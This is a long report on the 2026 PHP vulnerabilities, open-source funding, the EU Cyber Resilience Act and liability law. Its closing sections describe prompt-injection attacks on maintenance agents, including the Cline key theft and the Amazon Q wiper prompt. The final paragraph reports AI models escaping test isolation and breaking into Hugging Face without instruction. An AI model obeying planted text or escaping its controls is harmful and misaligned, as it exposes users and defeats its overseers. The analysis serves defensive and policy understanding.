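In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months examining PHP's core. The Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the audit under its contract with the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers. Quarkslab reported 27 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says a tight budget narrowed the audit's scope.

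A developer contracted by the Foundation was fixing a problem that Quarkslab had found when the first signs of the memory flaw appeared. Mihail Kirov, who worked on the audit and wrote Tolmo's article, remembers reporting two problems in that part of the code, one of which was recorded only as a crash. The two accounts are consistent if the developer was fixing a problem Kirov had found.

Someone worked out a theoretical attack, but nobody found a practical one. PHP's security team drafted several repairs, but all had drawbacks. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), one would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly. It also had other flaws to fix whose consequences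 were clearer, so work on this one stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources.

In May 2026 the PHP Foundation used its Alpha-Omega grant to set up an Ecosystem Security Team under Volker Dusch to help PHP projects of all kinds. A month later Dusch wrote that the team had not yet had time to do much for PHP itself (PHP Foundation, *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*, 2026). The Foundation took on Alexandre Daubois in July to help with security reports. In September it used the Alpha-Omega grant to add Daniel Scherzer for a short period. Scherzer fixes weaknesses that don't count as vulnerabilities but would otherwise attract more reports (Barron, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem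 Security Team*, 2026).

The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Twelve days later it reported a working attack based on the flaw from 2024. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and fixing it immediately became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. On 24 August the security company Wiz reported more ways to exploit the flaw.

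Three companies found the same PHP flaw within two weeks, although Chainguard has argued that different people's findings rarely overlap. Attackers with similar tools could presumably have found the flaw too.

### How the secret got out

The project planned to publish the fixes on 22 October. On 17 October Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Elizabeth Barron, the Foundation's executive director, told Reuters that the Foundation had no evidence that hackers had succeeded before the disclosure (The Express Tribune's *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026)). Both statements may be true, since the attempt may have failed. But it suggests that someone other than the finders and distributors already knew something about the flaws.

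At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online with a wrong release time and an inflated severity score. The Foundation announced the flaws early and brought the release forward by a day. It did not release the fixes immediately because Linux distributors were still packaging them for users. At around 20:00, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original.

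Early the next morning Chainguard published software that contained the fix. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while other users were still waiting for it, Greig reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance on condition of secrecy, did not answer Greig's questions. The project released the new versions at 13:40 UTC, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), 20 minutes before the time given in the French government's alert, CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans PHP* (2026).

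Krazit (2026) notes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that many organisations had already switched their websites off to be safe. Greig counts hundreds of sites taken offline that day. In Germany these included the state of Hesse's website and the online police stations. Knebel (2026) argues in *Der Staat fährt schwarz. Oktober 2026 im E-Government-Rückblick* that an authority without a list of its software components can only go offline. InfoQ similarly describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had installed.

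In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares the affair to a flaw Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system in 2008, which many companies also had to fix in secret. She expects many more such disclosures because people are using AI to examine the same foundational code.

### Who paid for each step

| Work | Who did it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, 2024 | Quarkslab and a Foundation contractor | German taxpayers and the Foundation's donors |
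| Finding, 2026 | Calif, OpenAI and Wiz | OpenAI and the security companies |
| Triage | PHP's security team and the Ecosystem Security Team | The Foundation's donors, the Alpha-Omega grant and unpaid volunteers |
| Fixing | Core developers | Mainly the Foundation's donors, with unpaid volunteers |
| Coordination | The Foundation, the finders and the distributors | Donors, the Alpha-Omega grant and each company for its own staff |
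| Packaging | Linux distributors and volunteers such as Ondřej Surý | Distributors, while Surý volunteered |
| Emergency installation | Website operators and hosting companies | The operators and their customers |

Hardly anyone has published what their part cost, so only a rough estimate is possible. If five people worked full-time on the repair from 11 August to 21 October, their work would have cost about $160,000 before overtime, at the FreeBSD grant's rate of $167,000 per person-year. The Foundation says people eventually worked through weekends and around the clock, so the real figure could be higher.

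Installing the fixes probably cost far more than making them. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses that were running PHP. If a million of those servers each needed a person for 15 minutes, the work took 250,000 hours and cost about $23 million. That is over 140 times the estimate for making the fixes, and about 30 years of the Foundation's spending at the 2025 level. Many servers update themselves, so a million may be too many, but the estimate also leaves out the cost of websites being offline. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, users spent more on a few days of patching than the Foundation spends in two years.

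PHP's security team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October. Over the same period, it worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Christopher Robinson puts triage at two to eight hours per report. At that rate, 100 reports take 200 to 800 hours, or roughly 13 to 53 hours a week. AI helps the team group and check reports, but Daubois (2026) says in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a person reads each one and tries to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict.

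### The Foundation's finances

The PHP Foundation publishes its accounts:

| | 2021–2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated | $712,484 | $478,767 | $683,550 | $730,534 |
| Received after fees | $622,211 | $418,669 | $600,440 | $645,191 |
| Spent | $133,285 | $275,181 | $635,487 | $784,376 |

The Foundation spent about 15 cents in 2025 for each of the 5.1 million addresses. At FreeBSD's rate, its total spending would pay for fewer than five person-years, but it had 11 developers on contract at the end of that year, some of them part-time. They wrote about 42% of the changes to PHP's core, so Quintin's description of PHP as the spare-time work of a few volunteers is out of date, although volunteers still do much of the work.

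The Foundation had 536 sponsors in 2025, substantially fewer than the year before, but they gave 7% more in total. It spent $139,000 more than it received to keep its developers. It still has reserves, but it can't do this every year. By October 2026 it had one full-time employee, Barron, and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. The number of proposed changes to PHP had nearly doubled in a year, but the number of contributors had not.

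The Foundation also depends heavily on Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, and JetBrains, which sells programming tools. Together they had given more than $1.2 million since late 2021, according to *PHP Foundation*, the Foundation's donation page on Open Collective. All donors together had given $2.6 million by the end of 2025.

Governments spend much larger sums on software written in PHP. *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (Bergmann, 2026) points out that Germany has budgeted €108 million over four years for a new version of the system behind its federal websites. Bergmann declines to argue from this that PHP deserves more, and the comparison is loose, since most of the money pays for moving websites to the new system. But 1% of the €108 million would be more than the Foundation received in 2025.

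Knebel's title means that the state travels without a ticket, and Knebel argues that public bodies could buy maintenance through their ordinary procurement contracts. But Germany did pay for the audit, and its Sovereign Tech Fund is the Foundation's third-largest donor on Open Collective, with about $214,000 since February 2024. That money comes from one agency, though, and the many authorities that switched off their websites pay nothing automatically when they adopt a PHP system.

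### What more money could have changed

The Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the repair full-time. That is easy to believe, because few developers know PHP's engine well enough to change how it handles memory, and someone with another job cannot leave that job for ten weeks.

But funding did not end the stall. The Foundation spent $1.4 million in 2024 and 2025, and the memory flaw remained. The security staff who arrived in May and July 2026 did not make it the top priority. Work sped up sharply on 11 August, when the team learned that the attack was real. OpenSSL got money and attention almost together after Heartbleed, but at PHP the extra money came a few months before proof of the attack, and the proof seems to have mattered more. This is only one case, and Dusch spent the first weeks on other projects, so the new posts might have made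 a difference given time.

A funder could perhaps have gotten the proof sooner by paying a specialist for four weeks in 2024, which would have cost about $13,000 at FreeBSD's rate. But no funder could have known which finding deserved those weeks. Spending four weeks on each of the audit's 27 vulnerabilities would have cost nearly $350,000, more than half of what the Foundation received that year, and without the AI models of 2026 the specialist might still have failed. Kirov attributes the two-year gap to the falling cost of examining the code, which itself had not changed. A funder who pays for an audit today can afford to have every suspicious crash checked for a possible attack.

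More money could also have given the team more ways to fix the flaws. The team thought it impossible to coordinate changes to thousands of extensions, but paid staff could have written some of those changes. Even then, many extensions probably have no maintainer who would accept them, and users would have had to update every extension along with PHP.

The decision process needed a different remedy. Majority voting costs nothing and lets a team choose an imperfect repair even when a member is worried about it. The security team has since begun to decide this way. A donor could not have bought the change through the Foundation, because the security team runs separately from it. More staff might also have helped, though, since people who are short of time put off hard choices, and a bigger team could have tested the competing repairs until one was clearly better.

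A richer Foundation would not have prevented the leak, Calif's mistake or Chainguard's early release either. The project had asked many organisations to keep a secret for weeks, and had no obvious way to punish one that didn't. Chainguard's customers got the fix before everyone else, which is also what its paid services offer. A funder could help by paying for faster packaging, so that a project can release within an hour of a leak. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) and Dusch discuss how a PHP fix takes longer to reach a server than a browser update takes to reach a laptop.

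Old versions are even harder to secure, because the project repaired only PHP 8.2 and later. At least 758,000 of the 5.1 million addresses reported an older version. Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. CERT-FR told owners of systems running unsupported versions to isolate those systems and then upgrade. Somebody could pay to backport the fix, but people who have ignored upgrades for years may well not install it.

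It would still have helped a lot if the team had fixed the memory flaw in 2025. Most well-run websites would have installed the fix through routine updates before anyone had a working attack. The other flaw would have remained, so there might still have been an emergency in October, but attackers would have had one fewer way into the servers.

### Donations and appeals since October

By 23 October, two days after the release, Open Collective's lists of the largest donors included two who had started giving that month. The Chainguard team had given $50,000 and Patrick Brunner, an individual, had given $12,000. The page shows only the month, so Chainguard may have given before or after it broke the agreed secrecy. Together, the two gifts would pay for one engineer for about four and a half months at FreeBSD's rate.

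The Linux Foundation had given $183,500 since June, probably as the Alpha-Omega grant. That equals a quarter of all donations in 2025. But the PHP Foundation had announced Dusch's six-month post on 18 May, so funding for the post was due to run out about a month after the emergency.

The Foundation used its account of the flaws to ask companies that rely on PHP to fund its security work. Quintin, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls on corporations to contribute both money and people. Asking for people makes sense, because many projects are shorter of reviewers than of money. But engineers on loan need time to learn PHP's engine, so a company that wants to help in the next emergency would have to lend someone well before it.

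By late November some in the PHP world were calling the episode a success for funding. PHP Architect's podcast *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* is billed as explaining how the Foundation's funding "had PHP ready". PHP was ready in the sense that it had people to pay when the reports came in. But it had also had two years' warning, and potential donors may reasonably ask what has changed since.

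The need for paid work has continued after the emergency. After the October release, Bergmann turned what the two flaws had in common into a rule that a program can check: nothing that outlives a web request may still point to that request's memory. Two weeks later, the check found another flaw, in how PHP stores time zones. Bergmann (2026) explains in *The wrong crash* that this flaw also scored 9.2 and could let attackers run code on a server. The project released the fix on 19 November, and operators had to update their servers again.

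## What the law requires of companies that sell products containing open source

After the October emergency, the PHP Foundation could only ask for money from companies that depend on PHP. From December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (Regulation 2024/2847) will require companies that sell products containing PHP to deal with PHP's flaws in those products, whether or not they fund the Foundation. The Act covers software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU, wherever the supplier is based. It mostly excludes services that run on a company's own servers, so a bank that uses PHP only for its website has no duties under it.

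Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report attacks that exploit flaws in their products. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. In December 2025 the European Commission adopted a further regulation on when a national authority may delay sharing these reports with other countries. In July 2026 the Commission published non-binding guidance with 67 examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

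### Manufacturers, stewards and volunteers

A manufacturer is a company that sells a product, including the open source code inside it, under its own name. An open-source software steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open source software meant for commercial use but doesn't sell it. The Act doesn't cover volunteers who publish free code without making a business of it, or anyone who contributes code to a project that someone else controls.

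| | Manufacturer | Steward | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A company that sells routers | Probably the PHP Foundation | Lasse Collin of XZ |
| Must fix flaws | Yes, from December 2027 | No, but needs a written policy on handling them | No |
| Must report exploited flaws | Yes, since September 2026 | From December 2027, if it helps to develop the software | No |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

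Stewards must also cooperate with the authorities and report serious attacks on the systems they provide for developers. The European Union exempted them from fines for any breach, but preparing to comply still costs money. The FreeBSD Foundation, for example, has a project this year to prepare itself and FreeBSD's developers for the Act, according to Kamdem.

The Act's introductory text suggests that maintainers could become manufacturers if they take donations above their costs or charge more than cost for technical support. The Commission's guidance is more generous. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a project does not become commercial by having a donation link, even if the donations exceed its costs, or by offering support that users can buy separately. A router company can therefore sponsor a maintainer without making them a manufacturer.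 Charging for the software itself does make the seller a manufacturer, and using free software to earn money from other products can too. Tailwind Labs might have been a difficult case when it still sold templates alongside its free code.

Companies that publish both a free and a paid edition are in a less secure position. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) traces the problem to one word in the definition of a steward. The English version says "other than a manufacturer", which seems to bar a company that sells one product from being the steward of another. The French version says "other than the manufacturer", which bars it only for the same product. The Commission's guidance is more permissive than either and lets one company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of its free one. But all the language versions have equal legal force, and the Commission can revise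 its guidance.

### Duties that cost manufacturers money

Before selling a product, a manufacturer must take care that the components it chooses don't make the product insecure. It can check whether a library gets regular security updates, look for known flaws in public databases or run its own tests. It must also keep a list of at least the product's direct dependencies. The average application in Black Duck's data had 1,180 components, and if 64% were indirect, the minimum list could leave out about 755 of them. But the manufacturer must handle flaws in every component, so it would struggle to comply with only the minimum list.

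That duty lasts for as long as the company expects people to use the product, which normally means at least five years. The company must fix flaws "without delay" and give users free security updates. For software, it can stop repairing an old version if users can move to the newest one without paying for it or for changes to their systems, which reduces the need for backports.

Under the Act, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open source component must tell the maintainer, and if it writes a fix, it must share the code. This presumably also applies to vendors that sell private fixes. However, the Act sets no deadline for sharing a fix, and the maintainer doesn't have to accept it.

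The percentage limit on fines matters only to companies with a turnover above €600 million, since 2.5% of anything less is below €15 million. Micro and small companies don't pay a fine for missing the first reporting deadline. The article on fines doesn't apply until December 2027, so a company that fails to report an attack before then apparently faces no fine under the Act.

### A flaw in a router

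Suppose a company starts selling a router in January 2028 that contains a library maintained by one volunteer. Routers are on the Act's list of "important" products, so the company must either follow official EU standards or have an outside body assess the router before it goes on sale. Fermigier notes that the EU had not published any such standards by September 2026.

In April the company learns that attackers are breaking into its routers through a flaw in the library. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) sets out the reporting deadlines. The Act sets no fixed number of days for the repair, so the update date below is an assumption.

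| Day | What the router company does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Learns of the attacks, tells the volunteer about the flaw and begins to warn customers |
| 1 | Sends the authorities an early warning, within 24 hours of learning of the attacks |
| 3 | Sends a fuller notification, within 72 hours |
| 10 | Releases a free update, publishes a description of the flaw and sends the volunteer its patch |
| 24 | Sends a final report, within 14 days of the update |

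The company submits the reports through a single online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the response team of the country where the company makes its security decisions. That team normally passes them on to its counterparts in the other countries where the router is sold. The platform opened with no way to submit reports automatically, according to Fermigier, so the company's staff have to type each one into about 20 fields.

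The volunteer has no duty to do any of this. If the volunteer is on holiday or has abandoned the library, the company still has to fix its router. A foundation that helps develop the library would have to report the exploited flaw too. It is less clear how quickly it would have to act, because the article on stewards does not refer to the paragraph that contains the deadlines.

Suppose the company spends 160 hours finding the cause, writing the patch and testing the update, and the volunteer spends ten hours reviewing the patch and publishing a new version of the library. At the FreeBSD grant's rate of $167,000 for a year of 1,800 hours, the company's work costs about $14,800 and the volunteer's would cost about $930. The law makes the company pay for its own work but doesn't require anyone to pay the volunteer. Separate product liability rules cover compensation for customers whose networks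 the attackers damaged.

If the volunteer ignores the patch, the company has to maintain it in its own copy of the library and reapply it whenever it updates to a newer version. Ten hours of the volunteer's time could therefore be worth much more than $930 to the company, which might be willing to pay for it.

Other manufacturers may use the same library. Fermigier reads the law as requiring each of them to report the flaw if its product contains the vulnerable code and attackers could reach it there. Fifty manufacturers could send 50 sets of reports to the authorities and 50 messages to one volunteer. At half an hour each, the messages would take 25 hours to read, more than twice as long as reviewing the patch.

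If the attack happened today, the company would only have to send the reports and inform its customers. Under the Act, it would not yet have to repair the router or contact the volunteer. The main duties will not apply to routers it sells before 11 December 2027 unless it later changes them substantially, but the reporting duty covers those routers too.

### Whether the law moves money upstream

The Act requires manufacturers to pay for repairs in their own products, but it doesn't require them to pay maintainers. It could still make paying maintainers more attractive. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, a fix costs $8,000 after an agent has found the flaw, and each firm would gain $500 from it. The number of firms *n* that must share the bill before each comes out ahead is the smallest whole number for which

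*n* > *C* / *s*

where *C* is the cost of the upstream fix and *s* is what each firm gains or saves from it. With *s* at $500, it takes 17 firms.

Now suppose 100 of the firms sell products in the EU, and each would spend $3,000 to repair its own copy. They can no longer legally ignore the flaw, so an upstream fix saves each firm $3,000, and three firms together save enough to pay for it. Three competitors can agree on a payment far more easily than 17, although each would still prefer the other two to pay.

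Keeping private copies appears to be expensive. daily.dev's *CRA Compliance*, a summary of OpenSSF's survey findings, puts the average labour cost at $258,000 per organisation per release cycle, enough to pay for about a year and a half of work at FreeBSD's rate. OpenSSF concludes that investing upstream makes financial sense, but it has an interest in that conclusion. The average also probably covers many changes to many packages, so no single maintainer could save a company the whole amount. A company can also avoid much of the cost by contributing its patches upstream without giving any money.

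The strongest reason for a company to pay a maintainer is to get its patches reviewed sooner, because it has to keep a private copy while a patch waits for review. Large manufacturers that depend heavily on a few libraries may therefore buy support contracts or employ a maintainer. OpenSSL, which already sells support, could benefit, but a volunteer who has no company, doesn't send invoices and doesn't want a second job probably won't.

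It is cheaper for a company to send the maintainer a questionnaire. In January 2022, soon after Log4Shell, a large company asked Daniel Stenberg of curl to answer questions about Log4j within 24 hours, although curl does not use Log4j. Stenberg offered to answer once the company had a support contract. The Act does not entitle manufacturers to such answers from a volunteer, but they now have a new reason to ask because of it. OpenSSF expects manufacturers to contact projects for information and help when they trace an attack to an open source component. If 100 manufacturers each sent a maintainer a form that took an hour to fill in, the maintainer's time would be worth about $9,300 at FreeBSD's rate.

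AI agents weaken the case for paying for upstream fixes, because they make private repairs cheaper. If an agent lowers the cost of repairing a private copy from $3,000 to $300, an upstream fix saves each firm only $300, and 27 firms would have to split the $8,000 cost to save money. Most would presumably repair their own copies. Since the Act requires them to share the fixes they write, the maintainer could receive 100 patches for the same flaw, which would take 50 hours to sort at half an hour each. The 1Password experiments showed that agents' patches for difficult flaws are often wrong. The Act doesn't require a manufacturer to adapt its patch to the project's current version or to pay for the review.

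Manufacturers could avoid this by choosing one of them to send a patch on behalf of the group, perhaps through a pool like Akrites. They could also have an agent check whether the project already has a fix.

It is too early to know which response will be most common, because the main duties are still a year away. The early signs do not favour maintainers. In the survey that daily.dev summarises, 51% of manufacturers passively relied on upstream projects for security fixes. In 2025, 62% of respondents knew little or nothing about the Act, according to *The CRA Readiness Reality* (Liu, 2026). The share rose to 66% in 2026. Some of those companies will probably start paying when a customer or regulator asks how they maintain their components. More will probably begin with the questionnaire, the private copy or the agent, since all three are cheaper and the Act allows them.

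### Security attestations as a source of income

The Act may also give open source projects something to sell to manufacturers. Article 25 lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes for assessing whether open source software meets some or all of the Act's requirements. The resulting attestation would help manufacturers show that they had chosen a component with care. Developers, users or outsiders could carry out the assessment, and manufacturers or public bodies could pay for it.

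A working group at the Eclipse Foundation, a large open source foundation, supports the idea and says in *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) that attestations could bring projects lasting funding by making the projects more attractive to manufacturers. Sharing assessments could also save manufacturers a lot of money. If 100 manufacturers each spend $1,000 checking the same library, they spend $100,000 in total. If they share one good assessment that costs $10,000, each pays $100 instead of $1,000.

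But a published attestation is a public good, like the code, so a manufacturer that paid nothing would still save the full $1,000. A foundation could avoid this by giving the attestation only to paying customers, because the open source licence covers the code and not the foundation's opinion of it. At $200 each, 50 customers would cover the cost, and any more would help pay for maintenance. However, the foundation would have to repeat at least part of the work for new versions, and it might never find 50 customers for a small library's attestation. The Commission would also need to clarify that selling attestations doesn't turn a steward into a manufacturer.

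The programme could add to maintainers' unpaid work. Neag warns in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* that some proposals for self-attestation could upset the balance Article 25 is meant to strike, because they rely on upstream projects. If manufacturers came to expect an attestation from every project, volunteers would face the same questionnaire in an official format. Making the companies that want an attestation pay for it would avoid this. The Act allows such payment but does not require it.

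Nobody can earn money from the programme yet. Slides from FOSDEM, an open source conference in Brussels, listed a study of attestations as still to come in early 2026, and Fermigier found no programme in place in September. A project proposal at the Eclipse Foundation would have stewards write attestations themselves, which suits a foundation with staff better than a library with one maintainer.

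### Responsibility of software makers in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. In March 2023, President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and limiting their use of contracts to escape that liability. Like the EU law, the strategy placed responsibility on the company that sells the product, not on the developer of an open source component inside it. But it relied on lawsuits by customers, while the EU law relies mainly on regulators and fines.

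The proposal needed legislation, which Congress does not appear to have passed. The Biden administration also tried to use the government's buying power by requiring suppliers to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. In June 2025, President Trump cancelled plans to tighten this requirement. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask of its suppliers.

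Some American users will benefit from the EU's rules anyway. A US company that sells routers in Europe has to fix security flaws in them, and it will probably send the same update to US customers because maintaining two versions would cost more. Many US companies may not be ready to comply, since 72% of North American respondents in OpenSSF's survey were unaware of the Act.

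## Who is liable when an attacker hijacks a maintenance agent

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to repair their products, but compensation for people already harmed by a bad release falls under liability law. Courts will probably have to decide how that law applies to hijacked maintenance agents, because these agents give attackers a new way to reach a project's users.

### How planted text turns an agent against its project

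A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An agent that sorts bug reports is meant to follow the maintainer's instructions, but it also has to read reports from strangers, who can hide their own instructions in them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent that follows the hidden instructions is an injected agent.

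The damage depends on what the agent can access. If it can only label bug reports, an attacker can make it mislabel some. If it can also run programs on the systems that build the project's releases, the attacker may get the publishing keys, which a package registry uses to check that a release comes from the project. The maintainer may never have meant to give the agent those keys. Anyone with a free GitHub account can try this attack by filing a bug report, while the attacker behind the XZ backdoor spent more than a year gaining the right to publish.

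To prevent hijacking, most agents in use rely on either a warning in their standing instructions or a homemade list of permitted actions. Neither works every time, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), though Microsoft was promoting its own alternative. A project can also protect itself without buying anything, by keeping publishing keys out of reach of any agent that reads text from strangers.

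### Cline and Amazon Q

Cline is an open source AI coding assistant. In December 2025 its developers set up an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to answer new reports on GitHub. Anyone could start the agent by filing a report, and it had broad power to run commands. Security researcher Adnan Khan realised that an attacker could plant an instruction in a report and, through several further steps, steal Cline's publishing keys. According to his *Clinejection*, he warned Cline privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks. He went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and tried to cancel the exposed keys, but it deleted the wrong one.

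On 17 February someone used the remaining key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed the AI agent OpenClaw on users' computers. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline replaced it, according to The Hacker News (2026). A researcher at the security company Endor Labs considered the impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the altered version did not start it. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) also maintains that no malicious code reached users. However, the attacker could have used the same key to publish a program that stole users' passwords.

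It isn't certain that the attacker got the key through the agent. Khan thought this was the most obvious route and found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's release system around the end of January, but a court would want better evidence.

In the Amazon Q case, the planted text was meant for users' agents instead of a maintenance agent. In July 2025 an outsider added instructions to the public code of Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant, that told it to delete users' data. AWS included them in an official release of the VS Code extension on 17 July. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the extension had more than 964,000 installations in total. The number of users who received the altered version is not public. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident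 to a key with overly broad permissions. A syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. AWS replaced the key and released a clean version.

Neither Cline nor AWS appears to have paid compensation, and there was little provable harm to compensate. If cleaning up after each Cline download took half an hour, the total cost would be about $186,000 at the FreeBSD grant's rate of roughly $93 an hour. Hardly anyone would go to court over the roughly $46 that each download would have cost.

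### Negligence claims in the United States

A victim in the United States would normally have to prove negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises that state's general rule as holding people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. Khan's timeline would be strong evidence against Cline, which ignored a warning for more than five weeks and later called its response time "unacceptable".

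Even a victim who can prove carelessness may recover nothing. US courts generally don't award damages for negligence if the loss is purely financial and the victim has no contract with the defendant. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income after a gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. The rule exists partly because a single mistake could otherwise lead to unlimited claims, and a mistake in a popular library could affect millions of users. A company that spends a week rebuilding its computers after a bad release has mostly financial losses, so the rule could block its claim.

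The "as is" terms in open source licences are another obstacle. The MIT licence excludes liability for any claim, including negligence. That is a good defence against a company that chose to use the library, although many US courts won't enforce such terms when the defendant was grossly negligent. The licence is a much weaker defence against someone who never agreed to it, such as a patient whose doctor uses software that contains the library.

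### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Injured people must prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and poor protection against attackers can make it defective. Courts must ease the burden of proof in certain cases, such as when the manufacturer withholds evidence.

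The Directive doesn't apply to open source software that someone develops or supplies outside a business. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's library into a product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the library. The manufacturer owes the full amount even if an attacker helped to cause the damage, and neither a contract nor national law can limit what it owes victims.

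A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, so it doesn't protect a company that ships a hijacked agent's release in an update. The company could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not by what the company itself knew.

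Only people can claim under the Directive, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data, unless someone uses the data for work

Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't count on their own, though victims may have claims under other laws.

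### The possible defendants

| Defendant | Legal basis | Main defence | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Deliberate damage | Staying anonymous or abroad | Usually unknown |
| Volunteer maintainer | Negligence | "As is" licence, no duty to strangers | Personal savings |
| Foundation | Negligence | Little control over the project's tools | Often low |
| Company running the project | Negligence, EU product liability | "As is" licence, but not against EU product liability claims | Varies widely |
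| Agent vendor | Negligence, EU product liability | Terms of service, unsafe setup by the maintainer | High for large vendors |
| Hosting platform | Negligence | It only hosts other people's code | High for GitHub |
| Maker of the final product | EU product liability, contract, negligence | Contract terms that limit claims by business customers | Usually good, often insured |

The attacker is the most clearly to blame but the hardest defendant to find. Nobody has publicly identified the person who altered Cline.

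A case against a volunteer would depend on whether it was careless to give an agent access to publishing keys. Giving an agent that access was easier to excuse before the Cline incident. A volunteer who kept the vendor's recommended settings would have a good defence, but even winning costs money. The maintainers of the time zone file, for example, needed free lawyers when an astrology company sued them.

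A foundation can argue that it had no control over the agent if each project chose its own tools, but this argument is less convincing if the foundation supplied both the agent and the keys. The EU Directive generally treats software from non-profit organisations as non-commercial. A company can't count on the same treatment for open source or free code, because the Directive also covers products that a business gives away. A company that offers a free coding assistant to attract paying customers would probably count as a manufacturer.

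The agent's vendor can blame the customer for an unsafe setup. This defence would be reasonable in the Cline case, because Cline's developers had opened the agent to everyone and given it far more power than it needed. It is less convincing when the vendor's own tool is at fault. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that a GitHub tool from Anthropic could expose a project's secret keys when its agent read untrusted text.

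Vendors' terms of service also tend to limit claims to roughly what the customer has paid, perhaps $2,400 for a year's subscription, or nothing for a maintainer with free access. These terms don't bind other victims. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that under the Directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm that a defect causes to people, but not for lost money. It is unclear whether courts would call an agent defective for obeying planted text. Every current model sometimes does so, and the vendor could argue that the public isn't entitled to expect better.

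The Directive holds online marketplaces liable only in narrow circumstances, such as when a consumer buys a product that appears to come from the marketplace itself. A free package registry hardly fits that description. But a platform can also make its own mistakes. A flaw in npm's publishing system left more than 1,500 packages open to attackers, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). If an attacker had used the flaw, it would have made little sense to blame the maintainers.

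### Blaming the AI

A California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it covers volunteers as well as vendors. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that they couldn't have foreseen it, or show that someone else was at fault (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*).

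AB 316 probably won't matter much in a hijacking, because the natural defence is to blame the attacker, which the law still allows. It matters more when there is no attacker. For example, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal security tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A report covered in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) links the company's agents to a campaign in May that published more than 2,000 packages on Ruby's registry.

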